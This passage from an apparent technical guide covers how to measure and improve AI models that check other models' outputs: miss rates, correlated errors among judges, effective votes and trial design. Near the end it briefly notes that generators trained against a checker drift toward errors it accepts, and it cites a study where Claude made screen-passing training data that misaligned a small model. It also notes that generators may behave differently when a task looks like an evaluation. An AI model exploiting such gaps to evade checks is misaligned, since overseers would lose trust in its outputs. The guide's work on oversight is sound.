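3. Count the wrong outputs and those that passed the first run. If 40 are wrong and 8 of them passed, the miss rate is 20% and escaped errors make up 2% of all outputs.

4. Audit the labels. A second person re-examines every wrong output that passed, mixed with a random selection of the others so that the reviewer cannot tell which is which. If software did any of the marking, check that too. Chen discovered that an early marking program had misread the answers of wordy models, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

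5. Calculate the uncertainty. With 8 misses among 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 36%, so a team that needs a precise figure must label more errors. For phi or error consistency, Klein and colleagues recommend drawing a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, and repeating the calculation many times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

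6. Count the errors that passed both runs. Independent runs would both pass about 1.6 of the 40. If the actual number is 5, the checker is missing the same errors each time, and further runs will add little. A team can compare two different checkers in the same way.

7. If the miss rate is high, find out whether the checker is lenient in general or only towards this generator. Collect wrong outputs from another model on the same tasks and have the checker judge those as well. A lower miss rate on them suggests shared errors, but the other model's mistakes may simply be easier to spot. To rule that out, run a second checker on both sets, as Jin and colleagues did with six. If the second checker finds both sets equally hard, shared errors are the likelier explanation.

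8. Read the errors that passed. If six of the eight are invented audits, a search of the auditor's register would probably help more than another model's opinion.

Changing the generator calls for a new test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors may not work equally well for different models. A new generator may make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be hard for the checker to catch. If the generator's error rate fell from 10% to 5% while the checker's miss rate rose from 20% to 40%, 2% of all outputs would still be wrong and pass the check, the same as before.

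## Using a different model or several models as checkers

If a checker passes too many of the generator's errors, a team can replace it with one that differs more from the generator, or add more checkers and combine their verdicts. The generator and checker can differ in at least six ways, shown here for the supplier report.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The same model reads the finished report in a new session |
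| Instructions | The same model gets a differently worded request, or does not see the manager's original question |
| Role | The same model acts as an auditor working for the buyer |
| Model | A larger model from the same developer reads the report |
| Developer | Another company's model reads the report |
| Evidence | The checker opens the supplier's accounts and the auditor's register |

### New sessions, prompts and roles

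Changing the checker's conversation, instructions or role takes almost no effort, but the measured benefits are small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten ways of reviewing 30 pieces that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, an inconsistency or a missing feature. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 errors and gave each review an F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

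Claude's reviews averaged 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work and 28.6% in a fresh session, a difference that chance could explain. A sub-agent, a helper session with its own role, scored 23.8%, which was also not significantly different from the fresh session. Only a second review in the original conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%. A fresh session is still a sensible default because the self-attribution bias described earlier affects how a model rates its own work.

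Rewording the prompt does little to keep checkers from making errors on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models classify the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39 with the original prompt and stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the answer options or made the output more random. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues ran five small models as judges, each with two styles of prompt. On RewardBench, the errors of judges that shared a prompt style were no more correlated than the errors of judges that did not.

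### Checkers from another model family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. They measured how much a checker helps by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and solver accuracy is the share of all the generator's answers that are right. The gain is precision minus solver accuracy. In the example of 100 supplier reports, the checker accepted 77, of which 72 were right, so its precision was 93.5%. The generator got 80% right, so the gain was 13.5 percentage points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

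The gain applies when a team uses the accepted answers and discards the rest. If the generator instead retries each rejected question until an answer passes, the improvement is usually smaller, because the results still include the hard questions. Lu and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit on what retrying can achieve. In their tests with up to ten attempts, it predicted well which pairs of models would improve most.

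The main comparison used 21 models that had been further trained to follow instructions or reason. Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked itself, somewhat larger when it checked others in its family, and largest when it checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

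Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that checkers favour solutions that resemble their own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. The second is that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate self-review to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

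Some of the advantage of checking another family's answers may come from which models generated them. A model that gets 90% of answers right can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself. The same model has far more room to improve a weaker generator from another family, whose mistakes may also be easier to spot. Lu and colleagues averaged over different generators in each group, so their comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of using a different family.

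Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### One outside review or two

A team that already has a model review its own output can keep that review and add one by a different model. Song tested this with pairs of reviews in which every reviewer saw only the finished work. Two reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7%. Claude found 56 of the 85 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96, so the two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

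GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differed from Claude or because it was a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors on the 29 pieces with complete data, while the mixed pair found 82, and chance could explain that difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash also came from a different developer, but it was a weaker model and scored 24% to 27%, no better than Claude reviewing in its original conversation.

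To tell whether a reviewer does better because it is a different model from the writer or because it is more able, an experiment would need Claude and GPT-5.4 to each review work written by both. If only ability mattered, the same reviewer would lead by a similar margin on both sets of work. Each reviewer would do relatively better on the other model's work if being a different model also mattered.

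The 14-point gain warrants caution for other reasons too. Claude had planted the errors, so the experiment did not test whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally. Results also varied between runs, with Claude's three fresh runs finding 56, 37 and 29 errors and the mixed pairs finding between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, depending on which runs Song combined. The matching program compared findings with Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

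The best reviewer may depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude's fresh reviews had the highest F1, 40.7%, against 37.2% for the best outside reviewer. On the tutorials, each of the six outside arrangements scored higher than any of the four that used Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance. Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms that seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge. These made up about 9% of their findings that matched no planted error, and most of them wrongly said that a tool or feature did not exist.

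### How many votes a panel is worth

Nine checkers that tend to make the same errors provide less evidence than nine independent ones. The effective number of votes measures this loss. Suppose each of n checkers has a right-or-wrong record with variance v, and any two records have correlation φ (phi).

1. The variance of their average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ).
2. The variance of the average of m independent checkers would be v/m.
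3. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The average correlation between judges (phi) was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges with the same average phi would be equivalent to 1.95 votes, and no number of judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

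In Kohli's main task, nine models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items in the main task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

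Some of these items were ambiguous even to people, but ambiguity does not fully explain the models' shared errors. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. People also share errors. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set, about twice the figure for the models.

Using models from different developers helped only slightly in Kohli's experiment. The average phi was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between families, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to validate labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Weighting the votes also helped little. Among the methods that worked consistently, the best recovered at most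 11% of the accuracy that Kohli's panel lost through shared errors, even when it could use the right answers to set the weights.

The effective number of votes does not measure how accurate the judges are. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat each individual judge in it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that, for raw error rates, the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only if the judges' errors all have the same variance.

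A panel can gain effective votes and still be less accurate than a smaller one. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open-weight ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. The weaker judges' different errors helped on the safety set but did not make up for their lower accuracy on RewardBench.

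The formula is most useful as a warning against counting correlated votes as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether ten judges' votes showed a significant preference for one side. They found a significant preference in 79% of samples when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, compared with 52% when it treated each pair as a single observation.

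### Majority votes and single objections

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of checkers. Song counted an error as found if either reviewer reported it, while Kohli took a majority vote. Suppose three checkers each miss 25% of wrong outputs and raise false alarms on 10% of correct ones, as in the supplier example. If their mistakes are independent, the three possible rules give these results:

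| When the team flags an output | Wrong outputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one checker objects | 1.6% | 27.1% |
| At least two object | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 57.8% | 0.1% |

If the checkers always give the same verdict, all three rules miss 25% and raise false alarms on 10%, just as one checker would. Real panels fall somewhere between. Acting on any single objection suits work where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary review. Under that rule, adding a checker can never lower the catch rate, so a higher catch rate alone does not show that the new checker was worth adding.

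### A different kind of judge

Models that work in very different ways can still make the same errors. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas a language model can reason before it answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three lower-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five applied written criteria to the same essays, dialogues and other texts, and the researchers checked the models' verdicts against human ratings.

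They then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts, 84 errors per model, and checked how often the language models gave the same wrong answers. Of 252 language-model verdicts on Jev's errors, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To allow for common habits such as marking too low, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. From those rates, they expected only 50% to match. For Decider, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 48%.

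Some of these errors may reflect doubtful human ratings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed with each other. The human raters also worked from each benchmark's instructions, which the models did not see.

These shared errors limit what a team can gain from a cascade, in which a cheap checker decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. A cascade doesn't pass the first checker's confident errors to the second, which would have repeated most of them here anyway. With the three language models as second checkers, no cascade was more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. Majority votes did no better.

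The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. In the main comparison, cascades that started with Jev matched the most accurate language model for less than half its cost on seven of nine sets. A decision model may therefore be a good, cheap replacement for a language-model judge, but it is a poor choice for checking that judge's verdicts.

### The same judges with better evidence

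Giving checkers new evidence can help far more than changing the models. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made 300 false ones by changing a number and 300 more by changing a name. Three small models from different developers judged them from memory. When a number had been changed, all three accepted the same false statement 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name had been changed, they did so 18.1 times as often.

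Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a trusted reference for each statement. The models no longer unanimously accepted any of the false statements. This was a best case, because the references were always reliable and relevant. When the models instead received passages from a keyword search, they still accepted fewer false statements than they had from memory, but also fewer true ones.

### Programs that fail together

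The method Eckhardt and Lee analysed, majority voting among separately written programs, is called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

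In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed together. The programmers had made some of the same subtle mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for the shared faults. They concluded that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than it would if failures were independent.

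In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

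Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. If the limit is 6, the faulty versions wrongly report that the points do not fit. Ron and colleagues also traced some smaller faults to the specification's ambiguous description of angles.

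Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs:

| | Single programs | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Median failures | 0 | 0 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program. That program accounted for more than half of all failures, and without it single programs would have averaged 173 failures. Voting helped much less against shared mistakes. The groups that failed at all failed 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. Most of them therefore probably contained at least two programs with the same fault, and these could outvote a correct third program.

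Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied voting on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They divided the improvement from voting by the improvement it would have produced if failures were independent. For example, if voting raised the share of fully correct programs by four points, but would have raised it by ten had failures been independent, the result would be 0.4.

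The result was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. It was only 0.27 when three programs came from the same model, compared with 0.44 for groups with more than one model. Changing the language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS. The study didn't include the largest frontier models, and its competition problems are smaller than most real software.

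Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they used only general features of a grid, such as its size, and ignored how its values were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore share an underlying fault, and adding tests could reveal more overlap between them.

### When several checkers are worth the cost

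These results are consistent because a majority vote removes an error that only one checker makes, but not one that most of them make. Most checkers may make the same error because a problem is difficult, an instruction is ambiguous or a fact is missing. Ron and colleagues' groups gained mostly by removing errors that only one checker made. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member because many of its errors were shared by most of its judges, and because a vote can let several weaker judges overrule a better one.

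Suppose three models check a supplier report. If the writer added up a column wrongly, one model might miss the mistake and the other two catch it. If the report cites a plausible audit that never happened, all three may have no reason to question it. If "late deliveries" could mean late shipments or late arrivals, all three may choose the same wrong meaning. Adding more models could help catch the wrong total, but catching the invented audit requires checking a register, and resolving the ambiguity requires a clearer definition of "late deliveries".

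A team that can afford two reviews per output should therefore compare several options on the same few hundred labelled outputs: two runs of its best checker, one run each of two different checkers, or a single run of the best checker with access to documents. It should count both missed errors and false alarms. It should also test one run of the best checker without documents, since none of the studies here shows that adding a second review will always improve on it. If all the options miss the same errors, the team should examine the instructions and the evidence before paying for a third model.

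## Testing a checker before relying on it

A few hundred labelled outputs can show whether a generator and its checker share errors. A company that wants the checker to replace a human reviewer needs a stricter trial, because it will use any checker that passes. It has to set the pass mark before seeing any results, and usually has to label far more outputs.

### The trial in order

1. List the types of error that matter and rate how serious each one is. In a supplier report, a misspelt name is minor and an audit that never took place is serious.

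2. Set the pass mark, starting from the number of escaped errors the company can tolerate. If 5% of reports are wrong and it can accept one escaped error in 200 reports, the miss rate must be below 10%. Serious errors need a lower limit of their own. False alarms need a limit too, since people have to deal with them.

3. Draw outputs at random from the current generator's ordinary work.

4. Have two experts label each output against the sources. Neither sees the checker's verdict or the other's label, and a third expert settles disagreements.

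5. Fix the checker's model version, prompt, documents and tools, then run it on every output.

6. Count misses and false alarms for each type of error. An objection counts as a catch only if it names the real error, since a person who looks into the wrong paragraph may well approve the report.

7. Have the usual human reviewers check the same outputs at their normal pace, and count their misses in the same way.

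8. Apply the pass mark as written. A team that adjusts the checker after seeing the results needs fresh outputs for the next trial.

Letting a model produce the labels in step 4 defeats much of the purpose. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples used for testing, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

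The table shows an invented trial of 2,000 supplier reports, of which 100 were wrong.

| Error | Severity | Wrong reports | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name or wrong date | Minor | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0–11% |
| Wrong financial figure | Serious | 30 | 1 | 3% | 0–17% |
| Audit that never took place | Serious | 20 | 6 | 30% | 12–54% |
| All errors | | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4–15% |

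The checker's overall miss rate of 8% is under the 10% limit, but the true rate could be as high as 15%. The checker also missed 30% of the invented audits, which could do the most damage. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that automated evaluation can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven in this way.

### How many outputs to label

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n wrong outputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 wrong outputs, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that finds no misses in 300 wrong outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the team has to label about 6,000 outputs to find those 300.

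| Miss rate to rule out | Wrong outputs needed, with no misses | Outputs to label if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 580 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 6,000 |

Labeling 6,000 outputs at five minutes each takes 500 hours. If the checker misses even one error, meeting the 1% limit requires 473 wrong outputs, or about 9,500 labels. Even a good checker will often miss one. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would miss at least one of 300 errors 78% of the time, so a team that wants to allow for a few misses should plan a larger sample from the start.

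These numbers apply to each type of error separately. If invented audits make up a fifth of all errors, a company would have to review 30,000 reports to find 300 of them. Few companies can review that many, so they either accept a looser limit or have people keep checking the part of the report where the serious error occurs.

A test that takes less work is to label only outputs that the checker has passed. If 300 of these, drawn at random, are all correct, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. This shows that the generator and checker together are good enough at present, but it is weak evidence of how well the checker catches errors. If the generator gets 5% of outputs wrong, the checker could miss up to 19% of those errors and still keep the error rate among accepted outputs within 1%. If the generator later made more errors, more of the accepted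 outputs would be wrong.

### Real errors and planted ones

A tester can make 300 invented audits with planted errors in an afternoon and knows where each error is. A checker that misses many of these errors is not worth a full trial, but a good result on them can mislead in two ways.

The mix of planted errors may not match the errors the generator makes. Han argues, for example, that it can contain too few hard cases. A team can correct for this by measuring the checker's miss rate for each type of error and weighting each rate by how often the generator makes that type.

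Weighting doesn't help if the planted errors are easier to detect than real ones of the same type. Suppose a tester changes a supplier's revenue from £48 million to £84 million in one sentence. The profit margin two paragraphs later still uses £48 million, so a checker can find the mistake by arithmetic. A generator that misread the accounts would probably have used £84 million throughout, and arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error. Planted errors are therefore best for rejecting weak checkers and for getting a first look at how a checker handles rare, serious errors. The pass mark should depend on real errors wherever the team can find enough of them.

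### A trial that found errors in the human labels

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker called the Universal Verifier, which decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web. The checker first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and compares them with what the agent claimed. In one run, it found that the agent had reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page it had visited showed 2.8%.

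The researchers compared it with two existing checkers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. A miss here is a failed run that the checker passed.

| Checker and model | Misses, own set | Misses, outside set | False alarms, own set | False alarms, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
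| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

The 8% miss rate is a better guide than the 1% to how the Universal Verifier would do elsewhere. Its designer developed it over 32 experiments scored on the first set, so its prompts may fit that set unusually well. The outside set was probably also harder, because the other checkers missed more there too. The 1% is uncertain because the published percentages imply that the first set contained only about 59 failed runs. Even a perfect score on 59 would only show that the miss rate is below 5%.

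The annotators of the outside set judged each run twice, before and after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The rates in the table use the second judgments. Measured against the first judgments, the verifier missed 5% of failed runs but rejected 62% of the successful ones. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. After the annotators read its verdict and reasons, its kappa rose to 0.63. The researchers' conclusion that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore depends on labels that the verifier influenced.

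Many of the first labels were wrong, though. Annotators changed 34 judgments about success, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier pointed out a problem. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche that met several conditions. An annotator approved the run because the agent had set the right filters, then noticed a cheaper car in the results. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had passed in another benchmark and judged 8 to be failures, although stricter guidelines may explain some of these.

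Errors that the labeller overlooks distort a trial in two ways. If the checker overlooks the error too, the trial counts a correct approval, which makes the miss rate look too low. If the checker catches it, the trial counts a false alarm. The remedy is to collect blind labels first and then give every disagreement to another expert, who sees both verdicts and the reasons for them but not which came from the checker. Errors that both the labeller and the checker overlooked will still be missing from the count.

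### Whether a model can replace a human labeller

For some qualities, such as the clarity of a summary, no document settles the right label and people often disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each member of a small group of annotators. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

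1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the model's label and that annotator's label match the labels of the others.
2. Calculate ρf, the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the person, and ρh, the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρf > ρh − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
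4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model matches the other annotators better on 10 of 100 items, the excluded annotator matches them better on 15, and the two tie on 75. Counting ties for both, ρf is 0.85 and ρh is 0.90, and the standard error of the difference is 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins because the difference is three standard errors below the allowance. With an allowance of 0.1, the difference is only one standard error below, which is too little for the model to win.

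The choice of ε can therefore decide the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, but they accept other values if the user can justify them. The suggested values give the model the largest allowance when it is compared with experts, who cost the most. That makes sense if the aim is to save money, but it is hard to defend where a wrong label does serious harm.

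The test could also pass a checker that approved every supplier report, since most outputs are usually right. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, 89% of items had the top score, and they point out that a model that always gave that score would pass. Their remedy is to give more weight to items with rare labels. If 5 of 100 reports are wrong, each wrong one counts 19 times as much as a right one. This makes the result less precise, because the 100 weighted reports give only about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones.

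*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. The study tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items.

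One dataset had independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But even random labels can pass when people hardly agree with each other, so the researchers advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

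Both tests compare a model with the people who happened to do the labelling. Passing means the model is about as good as a typical member of that group, and such a person may still miss a third of serious errors. A company should use these tests where human judgment defines the right answer, and count the errors the model misses where documents can settle what is correct.

### Saving labels with the checker's own verdicts

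A company may also want to know how often the generator is right overall. The checker's approval rate is a biased answer, and human labels are slow. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two:

estimate = checker's average on unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − checker's verdict) on labelled outputs

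Suppose the checker approves 93% of 10,000 unlabelled reports. On 400 labelled reports, it approves 94% and people approve 90%. The correction is −4 percentage points, so people would approve an estimated 89% of the unlabelled reports. This method is unbiased however bad the checker is, as long as the labelled reports are a random sample of the same work. A poor checker can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the checker's influence when its predictions are poor.

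The number of human labels a checker saves depends on how closely its verdicts correlate with human ones. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that, with plenty of unlabelled outputs, the share of labels saved is about the square of that correlation. In the first table of 100 supplier reports, the checker caught 15 of 20 errors and raised 8 false alarms, which gives a correlation of 0.62 with the true labels. It would save about 38% of the labels, so 620 labels with the checker would give the same precision as 1,000 without it. But the result is an average for the generator and doesn't identify which reports are wrong.

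Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the judge's verdicts are also wrong 100 times. At best, the judge catches all 100 of the model's errors, so its own mistakes are all false alarms and half of its 200 objections are baseless. The correlation is then 0.67 and the saving is 44%. As errors become rarer, the best possible saving approaches half.

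In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit matters most when a company uses an older checker to evaluate a new generator. It applies to estimates of average quality, so it does not rule out using a weaker checker to catch individual errors.

A high agreement rate is a poor test of whether a judge can compare generators. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time could make a generator's score 10 points too high or too low if all its mistakes go in the same direction. If it overrates one generator and underrates another, it could rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

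### Alarms that need no labels

Some checker failures can be detected without knowing the correct answers. If two checkers are each right on at least 95 of the same 100 reports, they can disagree on at most 10. If they disagree on 14, at least one of them is less than 95% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, generalises this by searching for an answer key that would let all the judges meet a chosen standard. If none exists, at least one judge fails the standard.

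Such an alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when judges make the same mistakes, which models often do. Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration, on 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, seems to contain an error. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that two graders cannot both have been more than 50% right on each of the three possible verdicts. But the published counts are consistent with an answer key of 6 wins for the first model, 14 for the second and 5 ties, on which both graders exceed 50% for every verdict. The logic is still sound, and the alarm costs almost nothing to run, but a team should never conclude that the judges have passed just because it hasn't gone off.

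### Retries and training against the checker

A trial usually gives each output one chance to pass, but many systems let the generator try again after a rejection. If a wrong answer passes 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. To keep this chance at 10% over ten attempts, the checker could pass only about 1% of wrong answers.

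Real attempts are not fully independent. If the checker always rejects a particular mistake, submitting the same answer again changes nothing, but a generator that rewrites its answer may produce a version of the mistake that the checker accepts. The danger is greatest on hard questions, where few of the new attempts are right. Suppose the checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator keeps trying until an answer passes. The accepted answer is wrong 21% of the time if the generator gets the question right on 30% of attempts, and 84% of the time if it does so on only 2%. Without retries, most of those wrong answers would have gone to a person. For the same reason, the verifier gain from discarding rejected answers overstates what retrying can achieve.

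The trial should use the same retry rule as the finished system and count the final answers. The company should also cap the number of attempts and send the output to a person when the generator reaches it.

Training a generator to pass the checker has a similar but lasting effect. A wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so training makes both more common. Even if the generator has no intent to deceive, its mistakes gradually shift towards the ones the checker accepts, and the miss rate from before the training no longer applies. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Claude, given enough attempts, could produce training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

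Developers can also overfit the checker to the trial. When Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent improve their verifier, its kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts. The agent adopted one change after a high score and rejected two later versions that scored lower. It then reran the unchanged verifier, found that the high score had been partly luck, and later adopted one of the versions it had rejected. A team that tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one will usually overestimate how good it is, so the final trial needs outputs that nobody used during development.

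The trial's result is also weaker if the generator makes fewer errors, and perhaps different ones, when a task looks like an evaluation. Using outputs from the logs of ordinary use avoids most of this problem, because the generator produced them before anyone chose them for a trial.

### When to repeat the trial

When the generator is updated, the checker needs a new trial with new labels, even if the new generator is better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to hard maths problems. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models lost between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points of accuracy on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training them on the newer answers instead improved their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges also did worse on questions that were not in their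 training data, so a new kind of task is another reason to repeat the trial.

A change to the checker's model, prompt, tools or sources takes less work to test, because the team can run the new version on outputs it has already labelled. This doesn't work when a model reviews its own output in the same conversation, since Khullar and colleagues found that stored examples hide the model's bias towards its own output. The team also needs to replace some of the stored outputs after each round of changes, or the checker will gradually overfit to them. It needs to repeat the trial if the retry limit goes up, the generator has trained on the checker's verdicts, or sampling after deployment finds more missed errors than the team expected from the trial.

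## People judging with AI help

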